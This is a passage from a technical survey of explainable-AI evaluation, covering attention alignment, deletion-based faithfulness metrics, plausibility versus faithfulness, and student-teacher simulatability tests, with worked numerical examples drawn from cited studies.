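A penalty that improves a model's maps may not change the features the model uses to produce its output, so checking an aligned model requires tests that don't judge it against the human maps.

### How attention can move without changing the output

Suppose a classifier reads two-word film reviews such as "dull sequel". Annotators mark "dull" as the reason for the negative label, but the classifier has learned a shortcut, because most sequels in its training data got bad reviews. Its last attention layer holds one number for each position and uses the attention weights to add them up. The number is 0 for "dull", a word the classifier has not learned, and −2 for "sequel". With weights of (0.1, 0.9), the total is

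$$0.1\times 0 + 0.9\times(-2) = -1.8$$

which means a negative review. If a penalty moves the weights to (0.9, 0.1), the total shrinks to −0.2 and the task loss rises. Training then pushes the classifier to learn what "dull" means.

Now suppose an earlier layer has copied the content of "sequel" into the first position, so that both positions hold −2:

$$0.1\times(-2) + 0.9\times(-2) = 0.9\times(-2) + 0.1\times(-2) = -2$$

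Changing the attention weights no longer changes the output. The map puts 90 per cent of the weight on "dull", as the annotators wanted, but the classification still depends entirely on "sequel".

Transformers mix information between positions. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to the vector at each position in BERT. A position's own word supplied a median of 31 per cent of the vector's content after the first of 12 layers, and only 11 per cent after the last. Most of the content therefore came from other positions, but a linear mapping could still recover the original word from 93 per cent of the last layer's vectors.

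Different attention weights can give the same output even when no two positions hold the same value. If three positions hold 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 1. Brunner and colleagues proved that for BERT, whose value vectors have 64 entries, this generally happens in every attention head once a text is longer than 65 tokens. The proof takes one text at a time and holds the value vectors fixed, so it does not show that training will produce such weights. But training can lead to a similar mismatch between attention and output, as in the pronoun experiment in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019).

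### Deleting the highlighted words

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not test whether an explanation is faithful by asking people whether it is good, because people who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. The test should not depend on correct labels either, because a wrong output needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one.

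Most tests delete part of the input instead. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, give the standard formulas. Let $m(x)$ be the model's probability for its original answer to input $x$, and $r$ the words that the explanation highlights:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x\setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

As in the hate speech experiments, high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are the signs of a faithful explanation.

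Suppose a classifier classifies the review "tired sequel wastes cast" by adding up a score for each word: 0.5 for "tired", 2 for "sequel", 0.5 for "wastes" and 0 for "cast". It converts the total $s$ into the probability that the review is negative, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The total here is 3, so the probability is 0.95.

| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
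|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tired", "wastes" | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| "sequel", "tired" | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.03 |

An annotator would prefer the map that highlights "tired" and "wastes", but the other one is more faithful on both measures.

Both scores depend on how many words the explanation highlights. A *deletion curve* avoids a fixed cut-off by removing words in order of importance and averaging the loss of confidence along the way:

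$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big[m(x) - m(x\setminus r_k)\big]$$

Here $r_k$ contains everything deleted up to step $k$. With up to two deletions, a map that ranks "tired" first and "wastes" second scores (0 + 0.03 + 0.07)/3 = 0.03. One that ranks "sequel" first and "tired" second scores (0 + 0.22 + 0.33)/3 = 0.18.

DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights with LIME in this way on seven datasets. Attention agreed better with the annotators' rationales on five of them, but LIME was more comprehensive on all seven. On film reviews, attention scored 0.42 for agreement and 0.13 for comprehensiveness, while LIME scored 0.28 and 0.19. The test favours LIME somewhat, since LIME also works by removing words.

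### Where deletion tests mislead

Comprehensiveness can be low for a word that the model uses if another word in the input has the same effect. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.95 whenever a review contains "tired" or "wastes". If a review contains both, deleting only "tired" leaves the probability at 0.95, so an explanation that highlights only "tired" scores zero. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that deletion tests assume each part of the input contributes independently, which is false here.

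Sufficiency can make a poor explanation look good when the model has a default answer. If a model answers "no" even to an empty text, any handful of words will seem sufficient for "no". Sufficiency scores therefore need to be compared with the scores of randomly chosen words. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the words with the most attention had a sufficiency of 0.022, which would look excellent on its own, but random words scored even better, at 0.005 (lower is better).

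Deletion also produces inputs that no one would write. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, consider such tests unreliable for large language models. A model may still predict a sentiment from general knowledge after every sentiment word is deleted, or refuse to answer because the text has become strange. Even removing a comma can change its output. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that if the output stays the same after a deletion, the explanation may well be unfaithful. A changed output is harder to interpret, because the damage to the text may have caused it.

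One remedy is to retrain the model on inputs with the same deletions, so that such inputs are familiar to it. But this tests what a new model can learn from the remaining words, which the original model may have ignored. A precaution that needs no retraining is to also delete an equal number of random words and count only the difference between the two effects.

### Randomising the model's weights

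An explanation of a model should change when the model does. This suggests a test that needs no deletions: replace the trained parameters $\theta$ with random ones $\theta'$, compute the attribution map $g$ again, and correlate the two maps:

$$R = \text{corr}\big(g_\theta(x),\, g_{\theta'}(x)\big)$$

Suppose the trained model's map for an image with four patches is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0), and the random model's is (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05). The correlation between the two maps is above 0.99, so the trained model's map mostly reflects the image and the attribution method rather than what the model has learned.

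Wu and colleagues' comparison of gradient maps with readers' gaze allows an indirect version of this check. For film reviews, BERT kept more than a third of its agreement with readers when its weights were random, whereas the agreement of RoBERTa, another language model, fell from 0.47 to 0.04. Training therefore accounts for less of BERT's agreement than of RoBERTa's.

Passing this test is only a minimum requirement. A map can depend on the trained weights and still misrepresent what they do.

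### When the model and people use different evidence

*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) applied deletion curves to a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, and included human maps in the comparison. GLIMPSE is an attribution method that combines attention weights and gradients over all layers and all words of an answer. Shen masked the highest-ranked patches of each image in turn, and in a second test restored them one by one to a blurred image. The table gives the model's average confidence over the first 30 per cent of patches, on a scale where 1 is its confidence with the full image and 0 is its confidence with the blurred one.

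| Map used to rank the patches | Masking (lower is better) | Restoring (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Human maps from VQA-HAT | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The human maps identified the patches that mattered to the model better than either map computed from the model. Yet GLIMPSE's maps had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with the human ones. Some of the apparent mismatch between a model and people may therefore come from the attribution method.

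The rest is not necessarily a fault in the model. Asked what type of tennis court a photograph showed, people looked at the player, while GLIMPSE marked the orange surface and the lines. The model correctly answered clay. In another image, people looked at a rowing boat, while GLIMPSE marked the oars and the splash, which are better evidence of the direction of travel. In both cases, a penalty for disagreeing with the human maps would have discouraged the model from using good evidence.

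However, Shen also describes a mismatch where the model was wrong. When asked which sex used a restroom, the model answered both, and GLIMPSE marked the sinks rather than the urinal. These are single examples chosen for illustration. A mismatch is a good reason to look closer, but does not by itself show whether the model is wrong.

### Changing only the shortcut

The most direct test of a suspected shortcut is to change it, leave everything else alone and see whether the output changes. If "drama" has a score of 0, replacing "sequel" with "drama" in the four-word review lowers the total from 3 to 1 and the probability of a negative review from 0.95 to 0.73. The new text is as natural as the old one, and the test doesn't need an attribution map. For an X-ray network, the equivalent is to swap the metal tokens of two hospitals and count how many diagnoses change.

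The reverse test is also necessary, because a network that ignored its input would pass the test above. For example, replacing "tired" with "gripping" should make the network rate the review as less negative. Reich and Schultz's edited questions, in which a dog replaces the cat, are this kind of test.

This approach only works for a shortcut that someone has thought of and can edit separately. Nobody can swap the faint traces that a hospital leaves all over an X-ray, so the best available test for these is accuracy on images from new hospitals.

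### A checklist for an aligned model

The order below puts the comparisons that can explain away a gain before the tests that try to explain it.

1. Train a baseline on the same labelled examples, from the same starting network, and try as many settings for it as for the aligned model. Otherwise extra labels or more careful tuning may account for the gain. The final test data must play no part in choosing the settings.
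2. Repeat the aligned training with maps from other inputs and with random maps. In visual question answering, random maps reproduced the whole gain of two methods. Shuffled maps still contain general habits, such as looking at the middle of an image, and random maps do not, so both are needed.
3. Compare accuracy on the training set. If it falls while test accuracy rises, the penalty may simply have held back learning. A fall can also be a good sign, because a model that gives up a shortcut loses the accuracy it gained from it.
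4. Measure accuracy both with and without a distribution shift. A gain only where the training pattern is reversed may come from suppressing whatever was common in training.
5. Test faithfulness, and change the suspected shortcut. Agreement with human maps belongs in a separate column, since the X-ray network with the best maps was no better than guessing under one shift.
6. Repeat every version with several random seeds.

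Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, trained five brain-tumour grading networks that differed only in their random starting parameters. The networks' average accuracy was 89.5 per cent, with a spread of 2.0 points. If that spread is the standard deviation of a single run, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\times 2.0 \approx 2.8$ points. Many reported gains from attention alignment are smaller. With five runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between the averages falls to about 1.3 points.

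### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. They are averages over five runs of each version of an X-ray classifier trained with radiologists' gaze. Accuracy again varies by 2 points between runs. Map match is the correlation between the model's maps and the radiologists' maps, and the last column gives the share of diagnoses that change when the hospital marker changes.

| Training | Training accuracy (%) | Same hospital (%) | New hospital (%) | Map match | Comprehensiveness | Changed diagnoses (%) |
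|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 97 | 90 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 24 |
| Radiologists' maps | 93 | 88 | 77 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 15 |
| Shuffled maps | 92 | 88 | 76 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 16 |
| Random maps | 92 | 87 | 76 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 16 |

This result could look like a success in a paper that included only the top two rows. Accuracy at the new hospital rises by 7 points, more than five times the standard error, and the maps look far more like the radiologists'. The model also depends less on the marker, so it is actually more reliable.

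But the radiologists' gaze did not cause it. Shuffled and random maps give almost the same accuracy at the new hospital and almost the same resistance to the marker. The 1-point advantage of the real maps is smaller than its standard error. A small benefit is still possible, but reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 32 runs of each version.

Masking the highlighted regions now lowers the model's confidence by about half as much as before, so the attention maps show less of what the output depends on, even though they look better. The penalty is worth keeping if the model will work at new hospitals, but random maps would do the same job more cheaply. Doctors should not treat the attention maps as reasons for a diagnosis. If the two control versions had stayed near 70 per cent at the new hospital, with about 24 per cent of diagnoses changing, we would have attributed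 the improvement to the gaze data.

### Whether explanations should be plausible

Many researchers nevertheless judge explanations by their agreement with people. Jin and colleagues cite a review of papers from 2014 to 2020. Of the 181 papers in it that quantitatively evaluated a new explanation method, 68 measured plausibility, the most common criterion.

Jacovi and Goldberg object that plausible explanations can help people without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though every explanation would be false. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, they go further and call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because a plausible explanation persuades people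 whether or not the model is right.

Jin and colleagues compare an explanation method to a telescope, which should show what is there and not what the observer expects. They add an argument about people who work with an AI system. Suppose a person accepts its answers with probability $a$, and this probability is the same for right and wrong answers. The accuracy of the two together is then

$$a\,A_{\text{AI}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{human}}$$

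which can never exceed the accuracy of the better one alone. If the system is right 80 per cent of the time and the person 70 per cent, explanations so convincing that the person accepts 90 per cent of answers lead to an accuracy of 79 per cent.

The result changes if explanations look worse when the answer is wrong. Suppose the person accepts 95 per cent of right answers but only 40 per cent of wrong ones, and is right 70 per cent of the time after rejecting an answer. Together they reach

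$$0.8\times 0.95 + (0.8\times 0.05 + 0.2\times 0.6)\times 0.7 \approx 0.87$$

Jin and colleagues therefore want developers to make explanations more plausible for correct predictions than for wrong ones, rather than more plausible in every case. They tested 16 attribution methods on brain scans and found that methods with more plausible maps on average also produced more misleading explanations, meaning plausible maps for wrong diagnoses. The methods also differed in faithfulness, so plausibility may not be the only cause.

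Others reply that an explanation is useless if its readers can't understand it. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats plausibility as a precondition for understanding, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025) keeps it as a criterion because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. According to *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), users never said they wanted to understand how the algorithm works, and they may gain more from an explanation that fits their context. But the paper also says that an explanation can be meaningful to a user without being faithful or true.

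This reply confuses how readable an explanation is with whether it matches what the reader expected. Jin and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that recognises a bee by the flower it sits on. A coloured patch on the flower may puzzle people, but if the patch is labelled "flower", they can clearly see what the classifier relies on. The label makes the explanation easy to understand, but the explanation is still implausible, which is useful because it shows people that the classifier relies on the wrong thing.

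Herrewijnen and colleagues fall between the two camps. They want explanations that people can act on, but say it is unsafe to act on an unfaithful one. Plausibility and faithfulness need not conflict. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between them across language models, and larger models tended to do better on both, though the sample was small. But as *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out, the human knowledge used to score plausibility is independent of the model, so the score carries no information about how the model works.

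For attention alignment, the objection applies more to the evaluation than to the training. Jin and colleagues accept that training a model towards plausible maps may teach it better features, as long as the explanation method stays fixed. If it does, the model's accuracy and its response to a changed shortcut should improve. The penalty directly rewards matching the human maps, so a closer match is not evidence that the model has learned better features.

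### Trust in wrong answers

The evidence that plausible explanations make people trust wrong answers is less clear than the warnings suggest. Jin and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded tumours in 25 brain scans with the help of a network and its heat maps. The surgeons rated the maps' plausibility at 6.5 out of 10 on average when their final decision agreed with the network, and at 3.8 when it did not. Plausible maps may have persuaded surgeons to agree with the network, or surgeons who already agreed may have found its maps more convincing.

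*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases in which an AI system's suggestion differed from a person's first choice. People could tell right suggestions from wrong ones only to some extent, switching to the suggestion 48 per cent of the time when it was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong. These figures combine several types of explanation with a condition with none, so they do not isolate the effect of explaining.

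Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did isolate it. They gave secondary school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, too hard for most of them to solve, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. Participants earned a bonus for judging the answers correctly. The shares of accepted answers below are calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall.

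| Explanation | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct judgements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 53 | 54 |
| Argument for the answer | 75 | 58 | 58 |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76 | 55 | 60 |
| Summary of that reasoning | 65 | 52 | 56 |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 | 60 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but the increase in acceptance was mostly for right answers. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 5 percentage points when people saw an argument for the answer, and by 2 when they saw the full reasoning. Each group made fewer than 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the standard error of such a difference is about 7 points. The study therefore neither establishes nor rules out that these explanations lead people to accept more wrong answers.

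Showing arguments for and against an answer was the only format that noticeably raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, though these differences, too, could be due to chance. People who saw both arguments still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

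## Scoring explanations by how well they teach

One way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps people predict what the model will do, including when the model will be wrong. This is a stricter test than whether the explanation persuades them. Lipton (2016) and Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggested measuring interpretability this way. Researchers have since replaced the people with neural networks, which can learn from thousands of examples.

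Doshi-Velez and Kim described two tasks. In *forward simulation*, a person receives an input with an explanation and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also receives the output and predicts what the model will do when the input changes. Hase and Bansal (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that forward simulation is often trivial, because many explanations reveal the output. LIME's explanations, for example, include a predicted probability.

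### The student-teacher test

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, avoid this problem by providing explanations only during training. Their test has four steps:

1. The teacher labels a set of inputs, rightly or wrongly.
2. One student learns to copy these labels from the inputs alone.
3. Another student of the same design learns from the same inputs and labels, together with explanations of the labels.
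4. Both students predict the teacher's labels for new inputs, without explanations.

With $f_S$ and $f_T$ for the outputs of the student and the teacher, simulability on $N$ new inputs is

$$A(S,T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f_S(x_n) = f_T(x_n)\big]$$

The value of the explanations is the difference in simulability between the two students. Suppose the students label 200 new film reviews. The one trained without explanations agrees with the teacher on 150, and the one trained with them agrees on 164. Their simulability is 75 and 82 per cent, so the explanations are worth 7 percentage points. The correct labels don't affect this score. If the teacher labels every sequel bad, a student must label the good sequels bad too in order to agree with it.

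The student also needs a way to use the explanations. One option is the penalty from attention alignment, with the teacher's explanation in place of a human map:

$$L = -\sum_i \ln p(\hat y_i \mid x_i) + \lambda\sum_i KL(e_i, \alpha_i)$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the teacher's label, $\alpha_i$ contains the student's attention weights, and $e_i$ spreads its weight evenly over the words that the explanation marks. (The paper prints the penalty with a minus sign, but its text says that training reduces the divergence.)

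Suppose the teacher labels the review "tired sequel wastes cast" negative, and its explanation marks "tired" and "sequel". The target is then (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). If the student gives the negative label a probability of 0.7, the first term is $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$. If its attention weights are (0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2), the divergence is $0.5\ln 5 + 0.5\ln 1.25 \approx 0.92$. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is about 1.3, and most of it comes from the low weight on "tired".

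The other option also works for students without attention weights. The student learns to predict which words the explanation marks as well as the label:

$$L = -\sum_i \big[\ln p(\hat y_i \mid x_i) + \ln p(e_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

Pruthi and colleagues first checked the test on explanations that ought to help. When a BERT student learned from 600 film reviews in which human annotators had marked words, the attention penalty raised its accuracy from 75.5 to 81.5 per cent. Accuracy fell as they randomly deleted a larger share of the marks (correlation −0.72).

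### Which explanations taught best

For the main comparison, Pruthi and colleagues used a BERT teacher that classifies film reviews with 93.5 per cent accuracy. Each explanation method marked the 10 per cent of words it scored highest. The marked words differed widely between methods. LIME and attention weights, for example, had only 15 per cent of their marked words in common, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance.

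The table gives simulability in per cent for three combinations of student and training method, and the last column gives the comprehensiveness of each explanation. The LSTM student has no attention weights. DeepLIFT compares the input with a blank one, and layer conductance adds up the importance of neurons in the teacher's first layer. The "label code" marks the first tenth of the words if the teacher's label is positive and the next tenth if it is negative.

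| Explanation | BERT, attention penalty, 1,000 reviews | BERT, predicting marks, 4,000 reviews | LSTM, predicting marks, 4,000 reviews | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 93.6 | 71.1 | – |
| Random words | 90.6 | 94.1 | 75.8 | 0.04 |
| Label code | 82.8 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 94.0 | 77.1 | 0.32 |
| Gradient size | 91.6 | 94.3 | 77.3 | 0.11 |
| Gradient times input | 91.7 | 94.4 | 77.0 | 0.06 |
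| DeepLIFT | 92.0 | 92.0 | 74.8 | 0.06 |
| Layer conductance | 92.3 | 94.1 | 79.5 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 94.5 | 78.8 | 0.17 |
| Attention weights | 93.9 | 96.0 | 78.1 | 0.28 |

Attention weights helped the BERT students most, followed by integrated gradients. LIME hardly helped them, although it scored best on comprehensiveness, a measure that tends to favour it.

The advantage of attention weights depends on the student model. With the LSTM student, layer conductance and integrated gradients did slightly better in this comparison. The teacher was a BERT model, so its attention weights may be especially easy for another BERT model to use. Across all students and training methods, the rankings agreed moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.52.

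The LSTM results also show that "no explanation" is too weak a baseline. Random words raised this student's simulability by 4.7 points, two thirds of the gain from attention weights, and the label code raised it by 6.3. Predicting marks apparently helped the LSTM whatever the marks were. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that the label code does not beat training without explanations, which is true of most of their students but not the LSTM.

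Explanations helped the student most when it had few training examples. In a separate test on question answering, they improved its score by up to 7.9 points with 250 examples and 2.9 points with 4,000, but they no longer helped with 16,000.

Another problem is that a student can reach high simulability just by learning to classify reviews well, since the teacher classifies 93.5 per cent of them correctly. An explanation that marks words like "dreadful" helps the student do this even if the teacher relied on something else. To find out whether explanations convey the teacher's peculiarities, researchers would have to score the students separately on the reviews the teacher gets wrong.

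### Explanations that give the answer away

The label code shows why Pruthi and colleagues withhold explanations at test time. If a student received the code with each new review, it could read the teacher's label from the position of the marks and score 100 per cent without learning anything about why the teacher chose that label. The code is useless without the marks at test time, and it harmed the BERT student trained with the attention penalty.

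Withholding explanations does not prevent every trick. An explanation that listed all the teacher's weights would let a student of the same design copy the teacher exactly. Pruthi and colleagues therefore allow only formats that people can understand, such as marked words, and use students of several designs.

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, did provide explanations at test time. In their game, an explainer picks a few words from a text, and a simple classifier, the *layperson*, has to recover the original classifier's output from those words. They warned that an explainer trained to help the layperson succeed could use a trivial signal, such as punctuation or common function words. Pruthi and colleagues give the example of an explainer that sends a full stop for every positive text and a comma for every negative one. Treviso and Martins did not report that their explainers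 learned to do this, and they had barred 127 common words from the messages as a precaution.

Written explanations reveal the answer even more easily. For example, "the dog cannot be asleep if it is swimming" practically states that two sentences contradict each other. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this *label leakage* in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They used a language model, T5, as the student, and counted an explanation as leaking if T5 could predict the output from the explanation alone. By this measure, about 85 per cent of human explanations for a set of commonsense questions leaked the answer, as did about 97 per cent of those for e-SNLI's sentence pairs.

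An explanation that leaks may still be a good one, so Hase and colleagues did not discard these cases. They calculated how much explanations improved T5's accuracy in each group and gave the two groups equal weight:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(G_{\text{leaking}} + G_{\text{not leaking}})$$

$G$ is T5's accuracy with the input and the explanation, minus its accuracy with the input alone. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. For these 90, T5 predicts 63 outputs correctly without the explanations and all 90 with them, a gain of 30 points. For the other ten, it predicts 6 correctly without them and 4 with them, a loss of 20 points. The adjusted score is (30 − 20)/2 = 5 points, whereas the unadjusted gain is 25.

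The adjustment made a large difference. One model's explanations of sentence pairs let T5 predict 99.97 per cent of outputs, but their adjusted score was only 4.3 points, the same as for human explanations. Another model's explanations gave an accuracy of 93.7 per cent but an adjusted score of −15.8, because those that did not leak tended to mislead T5. On the commonsense questions, human explanations scored 14.7 and the best model's scored 10.3.

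Pruthi and colleagues doubt that averaging over the groups solves the problem. If every explanation leaks, one group is empty and the score is undefined. If all but one leak, that single example determines half the score. The measure also agrees only loosely with human readers. When three of its inventors took T5's place for 600 examples, their judgements of leakage correlated with T5's at 0.53, but the benefit they got from individual explanations correlated with T5's at only 0.29. Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations depended more on whether they leaked than on whether they helped T5.

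### Private codes

Label leakage can get worse when the explainer and the student are trained together, because the two networks can develop a code that works only between them. Treviso and Martins tried this in their game, and on film reviews the explanations also worked well for people. Human readers recovered the classifier's output 97 per cent of the time from an average of 2.7 words, such as "great" and "excellent", compared with 89 per cent from the five words with the highest attention weights.

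On sentence pairs, training the explainer jointly with the layperson network made its explanations more useful to that network but less useful to people. The network recovered 93.5 per cent of the outputs from the explainer's words, while people given the same words recovered only 58 per cent. People had recovered 72 per cent from words chosen by attention weight.

In these experiments, the explainer had access to the classifier's output for 20 per cent of the examples by the end of training. When Treviso and Martins raised this to 100 per cent, the layperson's success on film reviews reached 99.9 per cent. But the explainer used a much smaller range of words, as one would expect if the words were turning into labels for the classifier's output.

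Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) studied the same problem in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, using a teacher network that chooses examples of a concept for a student network. For "red", a sensible pair is a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one, because they have only their colour in common. When the networks trained together, the teacher never chose a pair of this kind, although 36 per cent of random pairs qualified. Networks trained together can use any code that both can learn, such as a picture of a giraffe for "dog".

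Milli and colleagues fixed this by first training the student on random examples of each concept, then freezing it while the teacher learned. Because the student had learned to expect ordinary examples, the teacher could succeed only by choosing informative ones. The teacher's pairs now had only the required properties in common 87 per cent of the time. This advantage disappeared when joint training resumed after the student's first lessons.

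The readable examples also helped people slightly. Participants who saw two examples from the teacher classified 76 per cent of new images correctly, compared with 71 per cent for those who saw random examples. Some of the remaining difficulty came from people's own assumptions, such as overestimating the importance of colour.

None of the explanation methods in Pruthi and colleagues' comparison learned from the students, so no private code could develop. It becomes a risk when researchers train an explainer to raise a student's score.

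### People as students

Experiments with people have mostly failed to show that explanations make models more predictable. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues asked 280 online workers to predict a model's answers to questions about images. Each worker practised on 50 images and took a test on 50 more. Workers who got no feedback during practice predicted the model's exact answer 21 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for those who saw its real answer after each practice guess.

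Attention maps, gradient-based heat maps and charts of the model's confidence made no significant difference, with or without feedback. People learned the model's habits by watching it, such as nearly always answering "no" when asked if it was raining. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the task themselves and found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations that were not there.

Hase and Bansal designed their study to isolate the effect of explanations. Thirty-two students first studied 16 examples of a model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and made a second set of predictions. The model got half the test cases wrong, so participants could not succeed just by giving the right answer.

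Of five types of explanation, only two had a statistically significant effect. LIME improved participants' predictions by 11 points for a model that estimated people's incomes from a table of personal data, but by only 1 point for film reviews. Explanations that pointed to a similar known case improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and about one would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance, so these effects are uncertain. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much they helped.

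Pruthi and colleagues also tried their own test on 30 people. Half of the test reviews were again ones the teacher got wrong. Average simulability was 69 per cent with attention weights, 68 with LIME and 75 with random words. None of the differences was significant, and they found no evidence that the ranking from machine students carries over to people.

These studies were small, and people can't go through thousands of examples in an hour as a network can. People also bring their own ideas about what makes a review negative. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) therefore proposes a more active test, in which people can change a text and see how the model's output and explanation change. They also have to edit texts to lower the model's confidence, which requires some idea of what the model depends on.

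### When a judge model and a trained student disagree

A language model can also stand in for the human reader without being trained on the explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared this approach with a trained student. They explained three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test based on Wikipedia passages. Both questions in a pair concern the same passage, which may not contain the answer.

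The judge, GPT-5-mini, received a model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second, with or without an explanation of the first. The student, Qwen2.5-3B, learned to copy a model's answers, with or without explanations in its training data. It then answered the second questions from the passage alone.

Some explanations came from an attribution method that alters parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. A template then turned the most important sentence or word into a statement of what the model relied on. The models wrote other explanations themselves, either as a justification after the answer or as step-by-step reasoning before it. The table shows how many percentage points each type added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

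| Explanation | Judge, Llama | Judge, Mistral | Student, Llama | Student, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Most important sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| The same evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
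| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 15.3 | 3.3 |

Explanations giving the most important sentence helped the judge considerably but didn't help the student. Qwen's results were similar, with gains of 14.7 points for the judge and 0.2 for the student. Step-by-step reasoning was the only type of explanation that consistently helped both.

Hong and Roth also correlated the judge's gains with the student's for each type of explanation and found the strongest correlation for step-by-step reasoning. Their published gains give correlations of −0.31 for sentences, −0.12 for sentences with words and 0.64 for single words. Each figure is based on only six values (two measures of accuracy for each of three models), so the sizes of the gains are better evidence than the correlations.

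The judge may not have had the passage, which is a likely reason for the disagreement. Hong and Roth's formula includes the passage, but the prompt they print contains only the questions, the answer and the explanation. In one of their examples, the judge without an explanation predicted that an office "was founded in 1890", although the passage did not mention the office. If so, a quoted sentence would help the judge by supplying facts from the passage, which the student already had.

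When the judge received step-by-step reasoning from a different model, its average gain was still 19.6 points, compared with 21.5 for the model's own reasoning. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the question rather than about the particular model. Still, the attribution method did select something useful. The sentence it rated most important improved predictions of Llama's answers by 16.9 points, while a random sentence from the passage improved them by only 4.5.

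The size of the benefit also depended on the judge. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the gain from Llama's most important sentence shrank from 16.9 points to 3.9, while step-by-step reasoning still added 17.9 points.

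## Learning explanations that make a student better

A score for how well explanations teach can also serve as a training signal. Fernandes and colleagues' *Scaffold-Maximizing Training* (SMaT) uses this score to adjust an explainer so that students learn to predict the teacher's outputs more accurately. SMaT uses no human labels and does not change the teacher.

### Two nested problems

The student learns as in the test of Pruthi and colleagues, but the explanation method is no longer fixed. It has adjustable parameters $\phi$, so the student that comes out of training depends on $\phi$. This gives two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

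$$\theta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_\theta\big[L_{\text{sim}}(\theta) + \beta L_{\text{expl}}(\theta, \phi)\big] \quad\text{on the student's training inputs}$$

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi L_{\text{sim}}\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big) \quad\text{on new inputs}$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the student's parameters, $L_{\text{sim}}$ is the student's error in predicting the teacher's outputs, and $L_{\text{expl}}$ is the distance between the student's attention map and the teacher's explanation. The inner problem is to train a student, and the outer problem is to find the explainer whose student makes the smallest error on new inputs without explanations. The objective uses this error rather than the share of outputs that match the teacher's, because that share changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

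An exact solution would require training a new student after every change to the explainer. It would also require differentiating through every step of that student's training, which is far too expensive. Fernandes and colleagues therefore use a single training step at a time and keep the same student throughout. One update has three parts:

1. *Inner step.* The student takes an ordinary training step with the current explanations, which changes its parameters from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$.
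2. *Look-ahead step.* The program computes one more training step from there. The result, $\theta'$, is a temporary student that depends on $\phi$.
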